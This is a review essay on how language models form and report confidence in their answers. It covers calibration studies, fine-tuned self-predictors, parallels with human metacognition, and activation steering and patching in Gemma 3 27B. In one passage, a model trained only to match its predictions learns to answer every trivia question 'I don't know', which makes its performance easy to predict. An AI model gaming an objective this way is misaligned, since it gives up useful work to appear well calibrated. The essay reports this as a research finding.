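| The question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| The question and the letter of the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| The question and the full written answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

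Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The eight-model predictor scored 0.390 above that, and 0.281 of this gain came from the question. This way of dividing the gain is rough, but it shows why the standing-knowledge view is plausible. The letter of the chosen option added 0.071, presumably because the predictor could compare that option with what it had learned about the subject. The wording added 0.038, perhaps because an answer that starts with "I believe" is less reliable than one that simply states a figure.

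Information about the particular model mattered little for ranking the answers. When the researchers trained the eight-model predictor without the name of the model that had answered, and showed it only the chosen letter, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. Its accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%. Knowing which model answered seems to help mainly with setting the overall level of confidence.

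Tests on new models and new questions gave similar results. The eight-model predictor, which had not trained on answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, predicted Phi-3-mini's successes with an AUROC of 0.876, better than the 0.853 of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model that was also new to the eight-model predictor, the two kinds of predictor scored nearly the same, at 0.877 and 0.876.

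The eight-model predictor transferred less well to new questions. After training only on exam questions, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. When the researchers used 5% of the trivia record to adjust its probabilities, without retraining the model, its ECE fell to 0.031.

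So the ability to tell better answers from worse ones carried over to trivia, but the success rates did not. A success rate is a good example of standing knowledge. A predictor has to learn from a record that a model gets 85% of such questions right, because it can't work this out from one answer. To rank answers, though, it could have evaluated each new answer it was given.

### A record of hits and misses

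Xiao and colleagues compare models with human forecasters. A forecaster can write down her predictions, check how they turned out and correct for her habitual mistakes. If only seven of the ten events she called 90% likely happened, she can be less confident in similar predictions. A language model normally has no such record when a user asks how sure it is. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and it seldom learns which of its earlier answers were wrong. They add that ChatGPT's memory feature does not provide this record, since it keeps sparse notes on past conversations and does not reliably track which answers were correct.

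On this argument, a model can have good standing knowledge of its own error rate only if training or the prompt supplies it. The results without fine-tuning are consistent with this. When Llama 3 70B judged its own MMLU answers, its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584 and an ECE of 0.200. The eight-model predictor, which has about a ninth as many weights, had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025 on the same answers.

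The researchers also tested prompts that included the five most similar questions a model had answered before, along with its answers and their marks. Qwen3 32B then gave a verbal confidence for the model's new answer. With this record, its AUROC for answers by Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.725 to 0.796, and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3 8B did not benefit, and its AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.726. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a similar split when they let models experience failures within one conversation. Some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, and others did not.

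The argument from history creates a problem for the standing-knowledge view, however. If an ordinary model has no record of its own performance, its knowledge of what is hard must come from elsewhere. It could come from text about what people find difficult, or about what earlier language models got wrong. A model that relied on such text would have only a crude idea of its own limits, and some evidence suggests that models' ideas of their limits are crude. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably fail, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

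Fine-tuned predictors therefore show how good standing knowledge of difficulty can become, but ordinary reports may contain much less of it. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.584 when judging its answers, well below the 0.747 it scored from the question alone after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it either lacked most of that information about difficulty or had it but did not use it.

### Beliefs and experience in people

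Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008), in *Information-Based and Experience-Based Metacognitive Judgments*, distinguish two ways people judge their own knowledge. In an information-based judgement, a person reasons from her beliefs. Asked how she did in an exam, she might recall that she is not very good at geography and studied for only an hour. In an experience-based judgement, she relies on a feeling that arises as she works on the question, for example because the answer came to mind quickly.

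People form an information-based judgement deliberately, when they need one. The feeling behind an experience-based judgement is a by-product of trying to answer, and it arises whether or not anyone asks for a rating. Information-based judgements go wrong when people have an inflated belief about their own skill, and experience-based judgements go wrong when ease of recall is a poor guide to being right.

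The standing-knowledge view treats a model's confidence as information-based, meaning that it draws on what the model already knows about which questions are hard. The closest thing in a model to an experience-based judgement would be a report that draws on how the answer came about, such as how probable its tokens were. The parallel between people and models is weaker for timing. People start information-based judgements when asked for them, but a language model could classify a question as hard while reading it, before the user asks about confidence. Confidence that exists early therefore need not be experience-based.

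An earlier experiment shows how much predicted and actual recall can differ. In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) had 60 students study 60 pairs of words and, after each pair, estimate the chance that they would remember it. One group expected a test immediately, another the next day and a third after a week. On average, the first group predicted 52% recall and achieved 53%, while the third predicted 54% and achieved 18%.

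The students surely knew that people forget. When the researchers asked other people to estimate recall after several different intervals, the estimates closely followed the real decline. But people did not apply this knowledge to individual word pairs unless something drew their attention to forgetting. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (judgements of learning) describes similar findings about study methods. After practice, people correctly say that forming a mental image works better than repetition, but their ratings of individual items do not reflect this.

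A language model's good general knowledge about difficulty is therefore not enough to establish the standing-knowledge view. A model could correctly say that questions about rare vocabulary are hard without using that information when it rates "form". It might also use information about difficulty that it could not describe.

Psychologists have also studied how people form overall judgments of their own abilities. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) had people decide which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block mixed two tasks, each of which was either easy or hard. In some tasks people learned after every choice whether it was right, and in others they got no feedback. At the end of each block they chose the task they thought they had done better on, and in the first experiment their pay depended on how well they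 had done on that task.

In that experiment, the 29 participants got 85% right on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones. Feedback didn't affect their accuracy, but it had a large effect on what they believed about their performance. They chose tasks without feedback less often, and they tended to prefer a hard task with feedback to an easy one without it. When neither task gave feedback, they chose the easy one more often than the hard one, so they had some way of tracking their performance without feedback.

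In a third experiment, 46 new participants rated their confidence in each choice on trials without feedback. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one they later chose, even after Rouault and colleagues controlled for their accuracy and speed. The researchers conclude that people build a global estimate of their ability partly from their confidence in single decisions. A follow-up, *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, found that people form sensible global estimates even when they get no feedback and nobody asks them for ratings.

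A person's standing knowledge of her abilities is thus partly a summary of many fresh evaluations. Rouault and colleagues suggest that general beliefs about ability may also raise or lower confidence in a single decision. If so, when a person says she is "80% sure", her report may reflect both a fresh evaluation and her general beliefs, and one would need several reports to separate them.

A language model can build such a summary only during training or within one conversation, where it can attend to its earlier answers and ratings.

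How much people rely on general estimates also depends on when they are asked. According to *Metacognition about the past and future*, people who rate their chances before a decision rely on their long-run performance, while ratings made after the decision better track how they did on that particular trial. If models resemble people here, standing knowledge should explain P(IK), which the model gives before answering, better than it explains a rating of "form".

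### Whether an outside predictor explains the report

The main objection to using fine-tuned predictors as evidence is that they do not show how a model produces its own reports. In the example of the woman who multiplied 17 by 6, a teacher who has marked hundreds of her sums may predict her mistakes as well as she can. But when the woman says she is sure of 102, she may have redone the sum rather than consulted a similar record.

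The objection is stronger for Xiao and colleagues because even their self-predictors differ from ordinary models. After thousands of training examples, Llama may predict itself using a method it did not use before training. Two predictors can also have equal AUROCs without being right about the same questions. Their main experiments measure the probability of "yes", whereas a user who asks for a percentage gets a verbal confidence, which need not have the same source.

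*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies reports that are closer to ordinary ones. It mainly uses OLMo models, whose training text is public. A model answered a question and then gave a probability that its answer was correct. The researchers searched the training text for ten passages with wording similar to the question and answer, and ten with wording similar to the request for confidence and the probability it gave. They estimated how training on each passage would change the model, and compared this with the estimated change from training on the exchange about confidence. The more similar the two changes, the more influence they assigned to the passage.

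They then compared every passage of one kind with every passage of the other and counted how often each kind had more influence. In OLMo 2 13B, passages about the subject had more influence 0.78 times as often as passages that merely resembled talk about confidence. The ratio was 1.42 in the smaller OLMo 2 7B, and it was also above 1 on most question sets in the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 13B may partly imitate how people express certainty.

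If that is right, the model's reports reflect its training but not knowledge of which questions are hard. They would be closer to a habit of speech or a default level of stated confidence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the same about the sentence "I am uncertain about this answer", which a model may produce because similar sentences appear in similar places in its training text.

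When the researchers left the model's rating out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed, moving from 0.78 to 0.75 and from 1.42 to 1.41. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But it also shows a serious limit, because ratios that barely depend on the model's rating cannot explain why the model gave 0.8 to one answer and 0.6 to another.

Defenders of the standing-knowledge view can answer the objection better by appealing to simplicity. If an observer with no access to a model's internal state can predict the model's errors as well as the model can, the accuracy of its reports gives no reason to think that it inspects that state. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* sets out a similar criterion from Song and colleagues, who count a self-report as introspection only if the model gets the information more reliably or with less computation than an observer could.

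The reply works well against claims of privileged access, at least until someone finds questions on which a model predicts itself better than others do, but it is weaker against the idea that models evaluate each answer. An outside observer can also evaluate an answer, as Qwen did when it judged Llama's, so equal performance by the model and the observer fits both accounts. To tell the accounts apart, one has to keep the question the same, change the answer from "form" to "burrow", and see whether the confidence changes.

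## The view that a learned general ability is exercised on each answer

A language model may have learned a way of judging whether it knows something, which it applies to each question. On this view, the model works out the 80% for "form" when it answers, using an ability it already has, just as someone who can multiply works out that 17 times 6 is 102.

If this view is right, gains from training should transfer. A model that learns to judge what it knows about trivia should also get better at judging what it knows about medicine, at making these judgments in Korean, and at deciding when to ask for help. Success rates don't transfer in this way, as Xiao and colleagues found when they took a predictor trained on exams and tested it on trivia.

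The account also predicts that a model's confidence will follow what it currently knows. Suppose a model learns that a hare's nest is called a "form", from training that doesn't mention confidence. Its confidence when asked for the word should then rise. A model that based its confidence only on how hard rare animal vocabulary usually is would give the same rating as before.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

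In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions. The five question sets covered medicine, academic subjects with four or ten options, and arithmetic with four or ten options. Each model made its prediction after seeing the question and options but before answering, so the task was closer to P(IK) than to P(True).

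The researchers kept whole topics out of training. They trained models on subjects such as physics and law, then tested them on history, philosophy and computer science. In arithmetic, they trained models on addition, subtraction and multiplication by larger numbers, then tested them on multiplication by a single digit.

The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy. They also measured output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right:

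$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally probable. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the rest, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if one of the others is.

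Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and question sets, the correlation between these figures and accuracy was 0.04, so they were nearly useless. After training, the correlation was 0.73.

However, the two figures measure different kinds of report. Before training, the models wrote a percentage. Afterwards, a probe read a number from their final activations instead. Yax and colleagues used written percentages for the first figure because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, but this means nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better self-assessment and how much from a better way of reading it. The percentages also came from an unfavourable prompt, with no worked examples and without the chat format that most of these models are designed for. The jump from 0.04 to 0.73 therefore probably overstates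 how much training improved the models' self-assessment.

On medical topics that it had not trained on, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The predictions were wrong mainly on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, because it predicted high accuracy for them. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although its accuracy was far lower on many questions.

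The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. To see whether the reversal came from arithmetic itself or from how similar the test questions were to the training questions, the researchers tested every trained model on all five question sets. In the table, a positive number means that predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative number means the reverse.

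| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five question sets | −0.13 |

Predictions also shifted from following accuracy toward following consistency as test questions became less similar to the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. Early in training, the models' predictions followed consistency. On academic and medical questions, they later followed accuracy almost perfectly for the questions in the training set, but never for the topics kept out of it.

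Consistency might have been easy to pick up simply because a model's final activations directly determine the probabilities of its options. The researchers therefore retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the layers. Predictions still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on academic and medical questions, by the same margin as before. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy almost disappeared, falling to 0.02.

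Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge and tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge. A model whose reported confidence follows its consistency uses information about its own state, which it can do for any question. A model whose reported confidence follows its accuracy has learned how well it does on familiar material, as an outside observer could from examples. On this reading, the general-ability account requires consistency tracking, and accuracy tracking is a form of standing knowledge.

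The comparison fits the arithmetic result less well. All the arithmetic test questions were of one kind, so the trained model could not have achieved a correlation of 0.99 across them by reporting its success rate for that kind. It must have used features of each sum. It may have learned enough arithmetic from 108,000 training questions to detect when the original model's top-ranked option was wrong.

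Consistency tracking is also limited as self-knowledge because it measures how settled the model is, and a model can be as settled on a false answer as on a true one. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness. People may be similar. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected whether they would give the same answer again more than whether they were right.

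A prediction based on consistency is also not fresh in the strong sense, because the model has not yet given an answer. But it depends on how the model currently divides its probability between the options, so it is more than a judgement of topic. Each model predicted only its own consistency, so the experiment leaves open whether another model could have predicted it from the question.

### Teaching a model facts about a fictional world

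People may feel that they know an answer just because the words in the question are familiar. Psychologists call this cue familiarity. A language model could rely on it too, claiming to know the answer whenever the names in a question were common in its training text. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*.

They put each question to a model in two separate conversations. In one, the model answers a trivia question. In the other, it says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. The researchers then measure how well the second reply predicts success in the first:

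$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of "yes" replies among questions the model gets right, and the false alarm rate is the share among questions it gets wrong. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that says "yes" to 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong therefore has a $d'$ of about 1. If the two shares are equal, $d'$ is 0, however often the model says "yes".

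A simple count of matches would be misleading. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.68% of the trivia questions correctly, and its "yes" or "no" matched its performance on 90.71% of them. Saying "yes" every time would have matched more often, on 92.68%. Its $d'$ was only 0.68, while OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 0.94.

To train a model, the researchers made many copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights toward those of the copies that did well. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a "yes" or "no" that matched its performance. The researchers needed the point for correct answers because a model trained only on matching learned to answer every trivia question with "I don't know", which made its performance easy to predict.

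Training raised $d'$ in all five models in the main test, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02. Before training, three Qwen models could already somewhat separate questions they would get right from those they would get wrong, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.68 when the researchers used the probability of "yes" instead of the reply itself. After training, all three scored about 0.75.

The next table shows how far the gain spread in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which trained on its own trivia answers in English.

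| Test | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, new questions from the training source | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA, another set of trivia-style questions | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open, general factual questions | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions, general factual questions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
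| ARC-Challenge, school science problems that need reasoning | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The gain appeared on every test, which counts in favour of a general ability, but it was much smaller on questions in other languages and on reasoning problems than on trivia. Park and colleagues point out that people often can't tell whether they will solve a reasoning problem until they try, so asking in advance is a poor test for such problems.

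Another test used a new format, a single prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions on which the model answered correctly or declined appropriately rose from 59.88% to 78.07%, although the model had never trained on this prompt. In the 14-billion-weight version, the share fell slightly, from 84.80% to 83.10%. This measure counts matches, so it has the weakness that $d'$ was meant to avoid.

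To test cue familiarity, the researchers used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the questions with their answers, which raised its accuracy on the set from 1.45% to 51.64%. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions was then 0.20. Next they gave the model the training described above, using only real trivia, so it never trained on whether it knew any of the fictional answers. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that the training connected the model's self-reports to knowledge it had just acquired.

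This is the right kind of test for the general-ability account, because the model's knowledge changed without its being taught which fictional questions were hard. The test rules out familiarity left over from the model's original training, but not familiarity from the new training, in which the model saw only the questions it was taught. If it said "yes" to questions whose wording it recognised, its $d'$ would rise in the same way. A stricter version would expose the model to all the questions but teach it the answers to only half.

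The published figures also suggest that the result rests on very few replies. At the end, the model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly. If it had denied knowing any of the answers, its replies would have matched its performance on the remaining 48.91%. They actually matched on 48.97%. If these numbers all come from the same replies, a $d'$ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said "yes" to about one question in a thousand, which means it denied knowing nearly every fictional fact it could supply.

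Before the training on trivia, the same calculation gives a "yes" to about half of the fictional questions. The model therefore became much less likely to claim knowledge of the new facts, which is the opposite of what the account predicts. Its few "yes" replies may still have been accurate, but $d'$ could change a great deal if a handful of replies had been different. An AUROC based on the probability of "yes" would be more informative because it would use every question.

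### Whether the ability carries over to actions

A general ability to judge one's own knowledge should guide decisions as well as reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests this in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty between the options when it answers the question separately. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer or defer.

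Training the model on the Delegate Game also improved its confidence reports. The only labels in that training were "answer" and "delegate", so the model could not have learned to use a confidence scale from them. Directions in the model's activations associated with confidence reports aligned with those associated with certainty about the answer. Intervening on such directions changed the confidence reports but left the model's answers about as accurate as before.

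The transfer from decisions to reports is good evidence that both tasks can draw on the same internal signal, but it doesn't show that training a model to give good confidence ratings would improve its decisions. The signal is also uncertainty between options, which is close to the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured, so a model could improve on both tasks and still be sure of its false beliefs.

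Such a signal may be easier to find in models' decisions than in their confidence ratings. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a version of the Delegate Game designed to discourage models from judging how certain to be by a question's surface features. After controlling for surface signs of difficulty, the paper finds that delegation decisions were, in most cases, more strongly related to the model's uncertainty between possible answers than ordinary confidence ratings were.

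Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, give a less encouraging picture of how models decide when to get help. They let a reasoning model work on a problem until it was about to stop reasoning, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to its reasoning. The model then continued until it answered or called a tool. Everything before the added sentence was identical in both cases.

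The researchers tested nine open models on two sets of about 1,000 multi-step questions each. Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

Saxena and Upadhyay then asked whether the sentences changed decisions on the right problems. They had already recorded which problems each model could solve without the tool. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed, or to answering without it on a problem it had solved. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been spread over the problems at random.

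A model that had judged its answer independently should resist the sentence when it conflicted with that judgment. It should ignore expressed doubt after a sound answer and act on it after a poor one. Most models did little of this. Qwen3-4B was the clearest exception, at 18.8 points above the random level on one question set but only 1.4 points above it on the other.

The result does less damage to the general-ability account than it may appear to, because the researchers wrote the added sentences. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to a claim about its confidence, not whether it can assess itself. A model that always followed the sentence would score no better than random, even if its internal assessment were excellent. Without any added sentence, the models in 17 of the 18 combinations called the tool more often on problems they would have failed than on problems they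 would have solved, by a median of 5.6 points. They had some information about which problems they would fail, but the added sentence had a much larger effect on their tool use.

### Calibration on new question sets

Training on confidence can also transfer when the model reasons at length. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion weights to state their confidence twice, before they start reasoning and after they answer. Each rating had its own target, matching the ideal P(IK) and the ideal P(True). The first target was the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were right, and the second was 1 if the answer it had just given was right and 0 if not. The reward for each rating was

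$$1 - (p - t)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $t$ is the target.

On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of the 7-billion-weight model by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for confidence only once. The improvement carried over to trivia and to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On both, the method had the best ECE and Brier score of those compared. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the method was competitive. Matching each rating to its own target reduced calibration error on all three new sets.

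Calibration did not carry over in this way for the exam-trained predictor of Xiao and colleagues. A rating made after reasoning can draw on whether the attempt went smoothly, which is evidence that a success rate lacks. However, calibration can improve without better judgement of individual answers. Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to Qwen2.5 1.5B and reduced its ECE from 80.4% to 7.8%, while its $d'$ rose only from 0.20 to 0.43. Much of the improvement in ECE can come from a model becoming less confident overall, and a model that becomes less confident on mathematics may also become less confident on science. The good Brier scores of Finlay and colleagues make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the Brier score also improves when a model separates right answers from wrong ones.

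### One ability or several overlapping habits

Transfer is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, because a simple habit can transfer too. Questions about obscure people are hard in TriviaQA, in FreebaseQA and in Spanish. A model that learned to answer "no" whenever a name was unfamiliar would improve on all of them without assessing whether it could answer the particular question. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models also worked on models not included in its training, without access to their internal states.

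How transfer fades also helps show whether a model learned one procedure or many separate habits. With one procedure, training on one topic should help about equally on every topic, apart from differences in task difficulty, whereas separate habits would each help only on questions like those that taught them. In the study by Yax and colleagues, accuracy tracking looks like a set of local habits because it stayed close to the training questions, while consistency tracking looks more like one procedure because it appeared on every question set that was far from training. A single trained model could do both, so some parts of the same report may come from one procedure and others from several habits.

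Evidence from inside models also supports this view, but not conclusively. When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of their weight changes to the original Qwen2.5 1.5B, its $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.75, compared with 0.93 when all the changes were applied. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may handle self-assessment. But 10% of that model is about 150 million weights, which could hold many separate habits rather than one general ability.

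*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models whose memory the researchers had partly degraded, models whose reasoning they had cut short, and models that answered from supplied evidence. It concludes that self-assessment depends strongly on where a model's competence comes from, rather than on how well the model performs. A model's self-assessment may therefore work differently when it recalls a fact than when it reads a document, even if it reports its confidence on the same scale in both cases.

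## When confidence is formed: evidence from interventions inside the model

A model might form its confidence in an answer while reading the question, while finishing the answer, or only after reaching the request for a rating. Probes alone can't show when this happens, because activations often hold information that the model doesn't use. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could predict Gemma 3 27B's rating from the activations at some tokens, even though those activations had no effect on the rating.

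They therefore changed Gemma's activations during a run and recorded the effect on the rating. If a change at one position alters the rating, the model was probably using something at that position to produce it.

### The order of the prompt

The main prompt has the following parts.

| Part of the prompt, in order | Role in the experiments |
|---|---|
| A line announcing a question and the model's earlier answer | Context |
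| The question, then the answer | Material for the model to judge |
| A line break | Post-answer position |
| The next token, which begins the request | Control |
| Instructions, ten confidence classes and a template for the reply | The colon in the template is a second control |
| The word "Confidence" and a colon | Final colon, where the model produces its rating |

The line break comes before the request, so the activations there would be identical if the prompt went on to ask for the answer in French.

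Activations at the line break can't reflect the request itself, but they could still reflect a learned expectation of some kind of check. The researchers collected Gemma's answers in an earlier run, with the confidence instructions at the top, and then pasted each answer into the prompt above. The first line of that prompt introduces "an answer you previously provided", and text that starts this way is often followed by a question about whether the answer is right. Placing the question and answer in an ordinary conversation would remove this doubt.

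Each confidence class starts with a different token, so Gemma's first token after the final colon determines its rating. The researchers could therefore measure how often an intervention changed the rating and, using the midpoint of each class as its numerical value, how far the rating moved.

### Steering the activations

Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations. To find a pattern for confidence, the researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

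$$v = \text{mean}_{\text{high}} - \text{mean}_{\text{low}}.$$

They then ran Gemma on other questions and replaced the activations $r$ at one position and layer with

$$r + \alpha v.$$

They scaled $v$ to 3% of the size of the activations at that layer and set $\alpha$ to 2 or 5. They used $-v$ to push toward low confidence.

Ratings averaged 0.55 without steering, and they rose or fell markedly when the researchers steered the line break's activations up or down. Only answer-time computation predicts this effect. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, as both accounts predict. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon in the reply template. The template colon is a particularly good control because it follows the same word as the final colon, and by that point the model has processed both the answer and the instruction to rate it.

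Steering changed the rating when applied at the answer's last token, but not at its first. The signal therefore seems to become usable as the answer nears completion. The researchers left the last answer token out of most later experiments because its activations also represent the answer, and changing them could alter that representation.

The steering pattern may contain more than confidence, however. It includes anything that tends to separate highly rated answers from poorly rated ones. If Gemma is usually confident about famous people and unsure about obscure ones, the push may make the subject seem more famous. The experiment shows that something at the line break affects the rating, but this could be a finished assessment or the raw material for one. (The researchers did rule out one simple source, hedges such as "maybe", by having GPT-4o-mini check the answers for them.)

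### Restoring and removing information

Activation patching tests whether a position holds enough information to restore a disrupted rating. To disrupt the ratings, the researchers took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the numbers representing each answer token, before the first layer, with averages from 100 other trials. A trial is one question with its answer and rating. Ratings fell to the lowest class, and the first token of the rating changed every time.

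They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer, leaving the answer scrambled everywhere else. They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched rating} - \text{scrambled rating}}{\text{original rating} - \text{scrambled rating}}.$$

Restoring the activations at the line break in layer 25 gave a recovery of 24.3%. If scrambling had lowered a rating from 85% to 5%, for example, this would bring it back only to about 24%. Restoring the next token's activations gave −1.4%, which is no recovery. Restoring those at the final colon in late layers brought the rating back almost completely, which is unsurprising because the model turns these activations directly into the rating.

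Kumaran and colleagues regard partial recovery at the line break as normal, since the scrambled answer was still affecting every other position. That is reasonable, but it means patching cannot show that the line break is the main source of the rating. Patching also cannot show whether the line break holds confidence or a copy of the answer's content, because either could contribute to the recovery.

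For noising, the researchers instead left the prompt intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This removes whatever was specific to the current trial. The average does not represent medium confidence. The researchers compare it to averaging the words "brilliant" and "terrible", which would not produce "mediocre".

Noising the line break or the final colon partly disrupted the ratings, while noising the next token had no effect. So the model normally uses the information at the line break, but it can often produce its rating without that information at any one layer. It may recover the information from another layer or position.

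### Swapping activations between answers

The researchers tried to separate confidence from content by swapping activations between trials. They took the line-break activations from one trial, the donor, and put them into another, the recipient, without changing the recipient's question or answer.

Suppose the recipient is the hare question, and the model has rated its answer, "form", as "Highly likely". The donor is a question about a painter, and the model has rated its answer as "Really unlikely". If the line break holds confidence, the swap should lower the rating for "form". If it holds only information about the painter, the swap might disrupt the rating, but a donor question about a painter that the model answered confidently should disrupt it just as much.

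The researchers therefore gave each recipient two kinds of donor, one with a similar confidence rating and one with an opposite rating. They matched donors to recipients on question and answer length. They used 400 high-confidence recipients and 400 low-confidence ones. Gemma had given only 221 suitable low ratings, so they used some low-confidence trials more than once.

Swaps from donors with ratings opposite to the recipient's moved the recipient's rating toward the donor's. This shift exceeded the disruption caused by donors with ratings similar to the recipient's, and it occurred whether the donor's rating was higher or lower. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

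The experiment doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the line break holds only content that happens to correlate with confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it does. A low-confidence donor may also carry over a feature such as "this subject is obscure", and the model might compute a low rating from that feature at the final colon. Donors with similar ratings control for the general disruption of a swap, but not for the transfer of such a feature. A stricter test would use donors whose subjects are equally familiar to the model but whose ratings differ.

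### The order of the layers

In all four experiments, the line break had its largest effect in earlier layers than the final colon.

| Intervention | Post-answer position | Final colon | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Peaks at layers 21–25 | Peaks at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Peaks at layer 25 | Rises sharply after layer 30 | No effect |
| Noising | Peaks at layer 25 | Rises after layer 30 | No effect |
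| Swapping | Peaks at layer 26 | Later than at the line break | No effect |

One would expect this order if the model retrieves information at the final colon that is already stored at the line break. The late effect at the final colon is weak evidence for this, since computing confidence on request would also produce it. The early effect at the line break is harder to explain by on-request computation.

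An intervention could also change ratings just by giving the model activations unlike any it normally produces. To check this, the researchers compared the altered activations with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Between ordinary trials, the similarity at the line break is usually between 0.998 and 1. Patching, noising and weak steering stayed within that range. Strong steering lowered the similarity to between 0.992 and 0.994, slightly below the range, so the researchers' description of all the changes as natural is a little too strong. But strong steering moved the next token's activations about as far without changing the rating, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

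### Blocking attention

The interventions so far show that the line break can affect the rating, but they don't rule out a separate evaluation at the final colon. To test for one, the researchers used attention blocking, which sets to zero the weight that one position gives another, so that no information passes directly between them in the chosen layers.

The researchers define on-request computation as taking place at the final colon, so if the model computes its rating this way, hiding the question and answer from that position should disrupt the rating.

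They tested this with a short prompt that asks for a rating as a single digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the answer and the final colon. Gemma's ratings remained informative in this format (AUROC 0.68). The researchers then blocked attention in groups of 12 neighbouring layers and counted how often the digit changed over 500 trials.

| What the researchers blocked | Ratings changed at the peak | Where the effect peaked |
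|---|---|---|
| The final colon's view of the question and answer | About 10% | No more than the control |
| The final colon's view of the token after the line break (control) | About 10% | – |
| The final colon's view of the line break | About 21% | Layers 30–36 |
| The line break's view of the answer | About 20% | Layers 22–28 |

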